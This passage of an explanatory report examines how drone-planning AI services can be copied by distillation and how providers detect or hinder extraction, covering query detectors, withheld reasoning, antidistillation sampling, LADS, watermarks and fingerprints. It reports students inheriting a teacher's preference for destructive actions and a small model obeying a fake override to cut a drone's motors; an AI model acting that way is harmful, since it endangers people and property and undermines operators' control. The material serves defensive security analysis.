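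In the single-step test, the student of the deletion-prone teacher chose a destructive action 34.3 percentage points more often than the unmodified model. Part of that rise was unrelated to the teacher's preference, because the teachers wrote short plans that went straight to one action, and students that learned this style sometimes chose a destructive action too quickly. When they could investigate first, both control students fell back almost to the level of the unmodified model. The student of the deletion-prone teacher stayed 20.0 points above the format-matched control, and this gap is the better measure of what it inherited.

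The size of the effect is very uncertain. Three training runs with different random seeds produced single-step rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%, the lowest of which is barely above the format-matched control's average. In a further test, a language model checked the 1,200 filtered plans and removed one. Retraining the 8.8% student without that plan raised its rate to 27.8%, which Dang and colleagues attribute to variation between runs. The three retrained students averaged 41.8%, so the extra check gave no protection.

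The researchers couldn't find what carried the preference. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the deletion-prone teacher's plans and almost none of the controls', so the selection of remaining tasks might have passed the preference to the student. But the effect also appeared in larger models, where the filter kept most of the plans.

The result between different model families is more relevant to an attacker who copies a hosted model, because the attacker usually doesn't know which model a planning service uses and may well start from a different one. With a Llama teacher and students built on Qwen, the rise was 9.3 points, although one of the three students chose destructive actions less often than unmodified Qwen. The researchers had also trained the teacher to prefer deletion, so a commercial planner's harmful tendencies are likely to be milder.

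The nearest drone equivalent might be a planner that chooses `land` too readily when hovering or returning home would do. Landing in a field of crops or on a road can be as hard to undo as deleting a file. An attacker might notice this tendency and remove every plan with an early landing before training the copy. Based on the evidence from file management, the copy could still land too readily when the situation is ambiguous. No study has tested this with a drone.

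Ordinary tests might not reveal an inherited fault. The deletion-prone student scored about as well as the unmodified model on general knowledge, science questions and arithmetic. When the task explicitly forbade destruction, students acted destructively in 0% to 3% of trials in every configuration but one, where the rate was 14.1%. If operators think to include it, a direct instruction such as "do not land outside the home area" might therefore suppress much of such a fault.

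### Starting from an open-weight model instead

An attacker who wants an unsupervised drone planner could download an open-weight model instead of extracting one. The DroneServer trials are some evidence that this could work. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* includes results for seven models from the DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax families, whose developers publish the weights of many of their models. Three of the seven passed nine of their ten simulated missions. Each model flew each mission only once, so the ranking means little, but the most closely guarded services clearly aren't the only ones that plan well.

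Large open models need powerful computers, and small ones did much worse. Four models with up to 8 billion parameters ran on a laptop. Two of them ran the whole set of missions. Both managed the basic flight and stayed inside the permitted area, but failed the same six multi-step missions. The list of available tools alone took up about 23,300 tokens of every conversation, and one model never processed it and replied within the time limit. A substitute trained on a service's ten functions wouldn't need such a long list. If extraction helps someone misuse a drone, it probably does so by producing a small planner that runs on cheap hardware. But the attacker could also distil such a planner from a large open model, without deceiving anyone.

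The objection also applies to inherited faults, since an open-weight model has faults of its own. One of the small models on the laptop, with 4 billion parameters, followed the fake override and cut the motors. An attacker who chose an open model would avoid the target's faults but would still have to test for others.

The objection is much weaker for an attacker who wants to probe or predict a particular service, because an unrelated model won't share its battery rule, margins or blind spots. But if the provider built its planner on an open-weight model, the attacker can download a close relative of the target without querying the service. Extraction would then add only the changes from the provider's training and hidden prompt.

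## How providers detect and limit extraction

A planning service has to show customers its plans, so the provider can't hide the output that an attacker wants to copy. The provider can limit who sends queries, look for suspicious patterns in them and return only the plan. It can also change the plans to make them less useful for training a substitute model, or to add a hidden mark. Most of these defences were designed for general language-model services such as chatbots, and some could be dangerous when applied to a drone.

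### Quotas and identity checks

Suppose the farm service allows each account 50 plans a day, five times what a busy farm needs. An attacker who wants 20,000 plans then needs one account for 400 days or 40 accounts for ten days. The quota forces an attacker who wants the plans quickly to hold many accounts, though it doesn't raise the price of each query. Identity checks determine how hard each account is to get.

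General-purpose language-model services have struggled to detect and limit extraction. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic found a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic then tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which were common routes to a fraudulent account. An attacker with 20,000 accounts could copy the farm planner by sending one query from each, which a per-account quota would not prevent.

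A drone-planning provider could check more about its customers than a chatbot company can. Aviation rules in the United States and the European Union require registration for most drones of 250 g or more, so the provider could ask for a registration number or tie each account to a drone's serial number. It could also compare the plans it issues with its customers' flight records. An attacker who requested surveys of 20,000 invented fields would have no matching flights, whereas a farm flies most of the surveys it requests. This comparison would wrongly flag a drone school that plans practice missions without flying them, and it would miss a reseller whose customers do fly.

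In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for accounts that use far more than their subscription suggests, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and traffic as heavy as a large business's. A legitimate inspection contractor could meet all three criteria in its first week. The agencies also want model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare their records, because the companies accused of extraction switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one.

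Sharing records matters when a planning service runs on a rented general model, because the model's developer may see the service as one large customer, with an attacker's missions mixed in among everyone else's. Only the planning service knows which account sent which mission, so it has to do much of the detection itself.

### A detector for windows of queries

A single query reveals little, since "Survey the edge of the field at 20 m" reads the same whether a farmer or an attacker sends it. In its February account, Anthropic said that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts distinguished the campaigns from normal use. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, turned this idea into a statistical test on a whole window of queries, which can come from one account or from many:

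1. The provider collects past queries that it believes are honest.
2. A small language model converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together.
3. The software compares random batches of honest queries with each other and sets the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the resulting scores.
4. It compares each new window of 1,500 queries with 20 honest batches and averages the scores.
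5. If the average exceeds the threshold, the software raises an alarm for the whole window.

The score is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard measure of whether two samples come from the same source. For new queries *x* and honest queries *y*, its square is:

MMD² = mean *k*(*x*, *x*′) + mean *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × mean *k*(*x*, *y*)

The function *k* measures similarity, from 1 for identical embeddings down towards 0 as they move apart. Suppose honest queries have an average similarity of 0.60 to each other. An honest window scores about 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.60 = 0. An attacker's queries, written from a few templates, might have an average similarity of 0.80 to each other and 0.55 to honest queries, so their window scores 0.80 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.30.

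Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 pairings of attack and honest queries. The attack queries came from four published extraction methods and consisted of medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text based on Wikipedia. The honest queries came from chatbot conversations and standard language datasets. The table compares the detector with the best of six older methods that the researchers adapted. That method measures how far queries lie from the average of the honest queries.

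| Attacker's share of the window | Alarms, MMD detector | Alarms, distance from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 100% | 99.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The false-alarm rate was probably lower than the 5% implied by a 95th-percentile threshold because each new window's score averages 20 comparisons, and so varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold.

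The experiment doesn't show how often the detector would flag an individual honest customer. The false-alarm rate applies to windows, not accounts, and each honest window was a random sample of honest queries. A real farm's requests aren't a random sample of all farms' requests, so a vineyard that films the same three slopes all summer could score as unusual just because its requests differ from those of other farms.

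Detection is more promising when applied to a service's combined traffic. Suppose 200 farms each send ten requests a day and an attacker adds 100, just under 5% of the total. The attacker would need 200 days to collect 20,000 pairs, and in that time the service would fill 280 windows of 1,500 requests. At a detection rate of 59%, about 165 of those windows would trigger an alarm, compared with roughly one false alarm every 250 days without an attacker. But the 59% is an average over easy and hard cases, so a careful attacker might go undetected in nearly every window. An alarm on combined traffic also doesn't identify the account responsible.

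Diluted attacks are much harder to detect in smaller windows. In a test on five of the pairings, the detector caught 74.4% of windows in which 5% of queries were attacks when each window held 1,500 queries, but only 1.2% when each held 100. A farm that sends ten requests a day needs 150 days to fill the larger window.

Attackers can also adapt their queries to avoid detection. On a film-review task, Liu and colleagues selected attack queries that resembled honest ones. When these made up 5% of the queries in a window, the detection rate fell from 84% to 70%, but at 10% or more the detector still caught every such window. The substitute model's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%, where guessing would give about 50%. Liu and colleagues describe these tests as representative rather than exhaustive and expect that stronger adaptive attacks are possible.

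The detector is less accurate if an attacker is already active when the provider collects its "honest" queries. When 1% of the collected queries were attacks, the share of windows detected fell from 59.7% to 31.0% for windows containing 5% attack queries. When 5% of the collected queries were attacks, the detector caught almost none of these windows and raised false alarms on 62.7% of honest ones, because it had learned to treat the mixture as normal. A new planning service could start with requests from customers it knows personally, then update the collection as crops and seasons change.

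None of these tests included tool use, multi-turn conversations or real commercial traffic. Drone requests may also differ mainly in their numbers, which would make them hard for the detector to tell apart. Embeddings of "a field 200 m by 100 m" and "a field 210 m by 90 m" are probably almost identical, so the detector could overlook an attacker who works through a grid of field sizes. Counting the distinct fields each account asks about would be a better test, because an attacker needs thousands and a farm has a few dozen at most.

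### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector accuses many honest customers if attackers are rare. Suppose a service has 10,000 honest accounts and five that are extracting its planner. The detector catches 90% of the extracting accounts and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the honest ones:

- True alarms: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5
- False alarms: 10,000 × 0.001 = 10
- Share of alarms that are correct: 4.5 / 14.5 = 31%

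More than two-thirds of the flagged accounts are honest, even though the detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of honest customers. If that rate were 0.3%, only 13% of alarms would be correct. At the original rates, 82% of alarms would be correct for a small service with 200 honest accounts and one attacker, because attackers make up a larger share of its customers.

Repeated testing flags more honest accounts. If the provider ran the test every week and the results were independent, about 5% of honest accounts would trigger at least one alarm within a year, or about 500 customers of the larger service.

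A second, independent test with the same error rates would leave about four true alarms and almost no false ones. But independent tests are hard to design, because honest customers who look unusual in one test tend to look unusual in others. The drone school, for example, asks about many fields, flies few of the plans and sends its requests in bursts.

The response to an alarm should depend on how much it would harm an honest customer. Asking an operator to confirm its registration number takes a few minutes. Suspending the account could leave a farm without a planner during harvest, so a person should review the evidence first.

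### Withholding reasoning traces

Large providers now mostly withhold reasoning traces. Google quickly switched from showing Gemini's traces to hiding them, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that fear of distillation was the likely reason.

Anthropic reported on 12 October 2026 that early evidence suggests its newer safeguards have reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that this figure refers to reasoning tokens, so it doesn't show how many final answers distillers still collect.

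According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic restricts the movement of reasoning between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, and penalises persistent abusers with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. The company says the classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. If that rate applies to each request, a farm that requests 3,650 plans a year could have up to about four wrongly blocked.

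The French technology site Clubic points out that Anthropic's figures are based on internal evaluations and that the company doesn't know how long the safeguards will withstand new techniques. A provider can count only the extraction it recognises, so the total would omit any campaign that escaped detection. The reduction is plausible, since Anthropic controls the reasoning and can test whether known tricks still work, but outsiders can't check its size.

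Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a defense against extracting Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude's API returns the reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the customer's software sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. A user could get Claude to print the hidden reasoning by editing the conversation before a block. The API now checks that each block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. If any of these have changed, the request fails with an error unless the developer has chosen to have the affected blocks removed.

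On some models, the rule applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, it applies to every account. Also, several newer models can read a block only if it comes from the account that created it or a linked account, which makes it harder for distillers to continue with a new account after a ban.

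Limits on extraction also affect honest developers. Anthropic acknowledges that software may need changes if it shortens old conversations, inserts reminders or changes the available tools partway through a session. Removing the reasoning blocks keeps the session running but can significantly increase the number of output tokens. Clubic reports that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests that produce no answer, even to legitimate customers. Anthropic says it has also given up trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

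A drone could encounter an error like this in flight. Suppose an integration keeps the battery reading in the system prompt and updates it before every step. The second request would no longer match the prompt that produced the first reasoning block, so the service would reject it. Adding each reading as a new message avoids the problem. Developers should test this in simulation before switching models, and they need an onboard fallback in any case.

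Withholding a planner's reasoning could do a lot to protect it if it controls the drone step by step, judging by how much Ishmam and Marino's web agents gained from their teacher's full responses. It gives less protection to a planner that returns a whole survey, because the output still reveals the route.

A drone provider could send the plan directly to the aircraft and show the operator only a map, but the operator could still record the flight. The operator would also find it harder to notice problems in the plan, such as checking the battery only at corners. Withholding token probabilities is a better choice, because few operators need them and they provide much more information for training a substitute model.

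### Antidistillation sampling

A provider can leave its output visible but choose words that make it poor training material. Yash Savani, Asher Trockman and colleagues developed a method for this in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). The provider can't know which model the attacker will train, so it uses a small model of its own, called the proxy, as a substitute.

The provider first works out which small change to the proxy's weights would most increase its loss on a task such as mathematics. It keeps two copies of the proxy, one unchanged and one with this harmful change. For each possible next token *v*, it then compares the probabilities that the two copies assign:

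Δ(*v*) = [log *p*harmed(*v*) − log *p*proxy(*v*)] / ε

Here ε is the size of the change. If the harmed copy prefers a token, training on that token tends to push a student towards the same harm. The provider's own model then draws its next token with a probability proportional to:

exp( log *p*(*v*) / τ + λΔ(*v*) )

As before, τ is the temperature, and λ sets the strength of the defence. With λ = 0, the model writes as usual.

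In tests on mathematics problems, students trained on the altered reasoning traces scored much lower than students trained on ordinary traces, even at settings that left the teacher about as accurate as before. The effect also appeared in a student from a different model family than the proxy. Larger values of λ harmed students more but also made the teacher less accurate. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) regard this loss of quality for honest users as the main weakness of methods that change a model's probabilities.

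In the farm plan, such a change could move the route closer to the no-fly zone. The plan turns at 60 m to stay 10 m clear of the zone. Suppose the planner assigns 60% to `60`, 30% to `65` and 10% to `55`. If the defence adds 1 to the exponent for `65` and leaves the others unchanged, with τ = 1, the probabilities become 40%, 54% and 7%. The most likely route would then pass 5 m from the zone. A plan checker would accept this route because it never enters the zone.

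A provider could apply the method only to reasoning traces and comments, not to the plan itself. That would be safer, but large providers already withhold most reasoning, and comments are only a small part of what a substitute model learns from a plan.

### Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling

Diao and colleagues leave the model's probabilities unchanged and control the random numbers instead. A language model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so its answer depends on the request *q* and on random noise ε, which a computer generates from a starting number called a seed. Their method, LADS, chooses the seed as follows:

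1. The service assigns the request to a group of requests with similar meanings.
2. It counts how many requests this account has sent in that group, including the new one.
3. It derives the seed from the group and the count, using a secret key.
4. The model generates its answer *G*(*q*, ε) with that seed.

Suppose 40 accounts each ask for their first survey of a rectangular field. They all get the same seed, so if one plan goes anticlockwise, the others probably do too. When an account asks again, its count rises and it gets a new seed. A customer with a single account therefore receives answers with exactly the usual probabilities, and repeated answers vary as much as before. An attacker who combines the answers from all 40 accounts gets many near-duplicates.

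In the simplest version, which ignores the content of requests, *K* accounts that each send *T* queries receive only *T* different outputs in total. The upper bound on the gap between a student's performance on its training data and on new data then shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* instead of 1/√(*KT*). With 50 accounts, the bound is about seven times as large (√50 ≈ 7.1).

For real requests, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*NT*), with extra terms for differences within each group, where *N* is the number of groups that the attacker's queries fall into. The theory therefore predicts a substantial effect only if the attacker uses many more accounts than groups. It does not predict one for an attacker with 40 accounts whose farm queries fall into 1,000 groups.

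Diao and colleagues tested LADS with a large Qwen model as the teacher. They wrote ten versions of each training question to simulate queries from different accounts. To imitate imperfect grouping, they gave versions in the same group the same seed with a probability of 70%.

| Test | Student | Before training | Ordinary sampling | LADS | Share of the gain removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 36% |
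| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 26% |
| MATH (competition maths) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 39% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 19% |
| HumanEval (Python programs) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 44% |

LADS reduced the student models' gains from distillation by between a fifth and nearly half. Every student still improved considerably, so the method makes copying less efficient but does not prevent it.

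An experiment with image generators shows how much the grouping matters. With 50 accounts and a million queries in total, perfect grouping and fully shared noise raised the student's FID, an error measure for images, from 8.5 to 29.8. When grouping accuracy and sharing strength were both 0.7, the FID was only 9.2.

LADS would probably protect a farm planner less than these tests suggest. The simulated attacker in the tests asked every question ten times, but the farm attacker can describe a different field in each query and learn something from each plan, even if the seeds match. LADS also has little randomness to control in a planner that nearly always returns the same plan for the same request.

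For flight safety, LADS is clearly preferable to antidistillation sampling, because it never makes a bad route more likely for any single account. However, it disadvantages people who use several accounts. Diao and colleagues expect that researchers who evaluate a service this way would see less varied answers, and they suggest offering them access without LADS. A security company with a separate account for each site could have a similar problem if its patrols all made the same "random" choices. An outsider might be able to predict a patrol by sending similar requests from their own account, since requests with the same group and count get the same seed.

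### The danger of secretly altered plans

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that US companies "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts". Secrecy matters because a refusal can alert the attacker, who can then open another account. An attacker who doesn't notice the altered answers wastes money on bad training data.

The advice to alter plans for suspected accounts is dangerous for a drone planner. In the base-rate example, ten of about 14 suspected accounts belong to honest customers. If each plans ten flights a day, they will receive 100 altered plans every day. The changes might reduce a safety margin, delay the return home or leave part of the field unfilmed. The plan checker would miss many of them, and the operator has no reason to look for them.

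Attackers may be better prepared than honest customers for plans the provider has altered. The advisory warns that the accused companies run quality checks to detect countermeasures. Someone copying a farm planner can use a simulator to filter out bad plans, while a farmer who trusts the service flies them with a real drone.

Anthropic first gave Claude Fable 5 invisible safeguards that degraded its answers when the system suspected distillation. In June 2026, three months before the advisory, the company apologised and called them "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). It explained that invisible safeguards had let it release the model quickly with very few false positives, while visible ones take longer to build because people can probe them. Anthropic now sends suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users can see when this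 happens.

A drone operator has a stronger claim than a chatbot's customer to know about such safeguards, because the operator approves each plan before takeoff. That approval means little if the provider may have deliberately made the plan worse. A provider that suspects extraction should refuse openly, ask for identification or limit the number of plans. It could also vary details that don't affect the flight, such as variable names, although this would barely hinder an attacker training a substitute model on the routes.

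A provider that suspects extraction should also be careful about openly refusing requests, because the drone may already be in the air. Suspending the account while a system like TypeFly is replanning would leave the drone without a planner when it needs one. The provider should block new missions but keep answering requests from flights it has already approved. An attacker could exploit this exception to collect a few more request-plan pairs, but landing the drone safely matters more.

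### Watermarks in short plans

Watermarks don't prevent copying, but they can help a provider recognise a copy later. A common kind uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into favoured and other tokens, with a new division at each position, and slightly raises the probability of the favoured ones. Without the key, the text looks ordinary. With it, the provider can count the favoured tokens and calculate:

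*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

Here *g* is the number of favoured tokens among *T* tokens, and γ is the share expected by chance. The result is how many standard deviations *g* is above its expected value.

Suppose γ = 0.5 and 60% of the tokens are favoured. In a text of 200 tokens, *g* is 120 and *z* is 20 / 7.07, or 2.8. About one unmarked text in 400 would score that high by chance. In a text of 2,000 tokens, the same 60% gives *z* = 200 / 22.4, or 8.9, a score that would practically never occur by chance.

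Drone plans carry much less watermark signal than ordinary prose because most of their tokens are fixed. After `takeoff(`, the planner must write the altitude the operator requested, whether or not the key favours it. The field plan has roughly 100 tokens. Suppose only ten allow a choice, and the watermark raises the favoured share of those ten to 80%. The other 90 are favoured half the time, so the expected number of favoured tokens is 45 + 8 = 53, and *z* is only 0.6.

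The provider would need about 4,400 tokens, or 44 such plans, to reach a *z* of 4, a level that unmarked text exceeds about once in 30,000 cases. In practice it would need more, because repeated text should be counted only once. If `takeoff(20)` appears in every plan, for example, the key gives the same result for it each time. Even if all 18 tokens of the short MiniSpec search program were favoured, *z* would be only 4.2.

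A provider also shouldn't watermark the numbers, because favouring `65` over `60` to match a secret key would change the drone's margin, as antidistillation sampling might. The watermark would have to go mainly in comments, variable names and choices between equally good routes.

A watermark in the plans is useful against extraction only if some of it passes into the substitute. Diao and colleagues cite Tom Sander and colleagues (2024), who found that a student trained on watermarked text retains detectable traces of the mark, even when only a small part of the training data was watermarked. They also cite a newer method, antidistillation fingerprinting, which adds a hidden signature during generation. Neither result comes from drone plans. If a substitute learned only half of the farm planner's bias, the provider would need four times as many tokens, or about 180 plans, to reach the same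 *z*.

The provider would have to obtain those plans from the rival's service, because observing a drone in flight reveals its route but not the variable names in its plan. A strong match could then support the kind of legal claim discussed earlier.

*Are Watermarks in LLMs Ready for Deployment?*, by Kieu Dang, Phung Lai and colleagues, reviews watermarks as a defence against model theft and concludes that they are not ready, because they can noticeably reduce the quality of a model's output. It reports that OpenAI built a watermark for ChatGPT but decided against using it, partly because feedback suggested that people might use the service less if its output were watermarked. Attackers can weaken many watermarks by rewording the text before training a model on it, though this usually reduces quality somewhat. Some attackers can also learn to imitate a watermark, so a match doesn't always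 prove where a text came from.

For a farm planner, a watermark's small signal hardly justifies changing the model. A watermark makes more sense for a service that returns long explanations with its plans, as long as the watermark does not alter the flight commands.

### Fingerprints in behaviour

A model's pattern of actions can identify it without a watermark. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, recorded the order in which coding agents searched, read, edited and tested files. A classifier given only these sequences identified the correct agent for 85.7% of new trajectories, compared with 11.1% by guessing.

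One of the models in the study, SWE-agent-LM-32B, was a student trained on trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Oderinwale compared how often each model used each action, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(*p*, *q*) = H((*p* + *q*)/2) − ½H(*p*) − ½H(*q*)

H is the entropy in bits, which measures how evenly a model spreads its choices. The divergence is 0 when two models choose each action equally often and 1 when they have no actions in common. If one planner hovers at a decision point 80% of the time and turns back otherwise, and another does the reverse, their divergence is 0.28.

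The divergence between the student and its teacher was 0.25, about half that between other pairs of models. They also shared their most distinctive behavior, running a test right after creating a file. This suggests that a substitute trained on complete trajectories can learn the target's way of working as well as its answers.

The comparison involved only one student and its teacher, and both ran in the same software framework, which can influence behaviour. Oderinwale found that two other frameworks left their own fingerprints, which could be identified with near-perfect accuracy. Models released around the same time also tended to behave alike. A low divergence is therefore a reason to investigate a rival, but the study doesn't show how often such a test would wrongly flag an independent model as a copy.

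For drones, fingerprints would work best on planners that choose one action at a time. Such a planner might repeatedly check its position before turning, or hover before every photograph, and the provider could observe this many times during a long mission. A complete survey plan contains fewer decisions, and most planners would start it with `takeoff` and end it with `return_home`. The provider should compare how planners handle situations with several reasonable options, such as an obstacle they could pass on either side.

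Unlike watermarks, behavioural fingerprints require no changes to the plans and put no honest operator at risk. A provider might be able to observe some of them from the ground, without access to the rival's software. But some behaviour patterns come from the drone's server or flight controller, so a provider would have to run both planners on the same equipment to isolate the patterns that come from the model.
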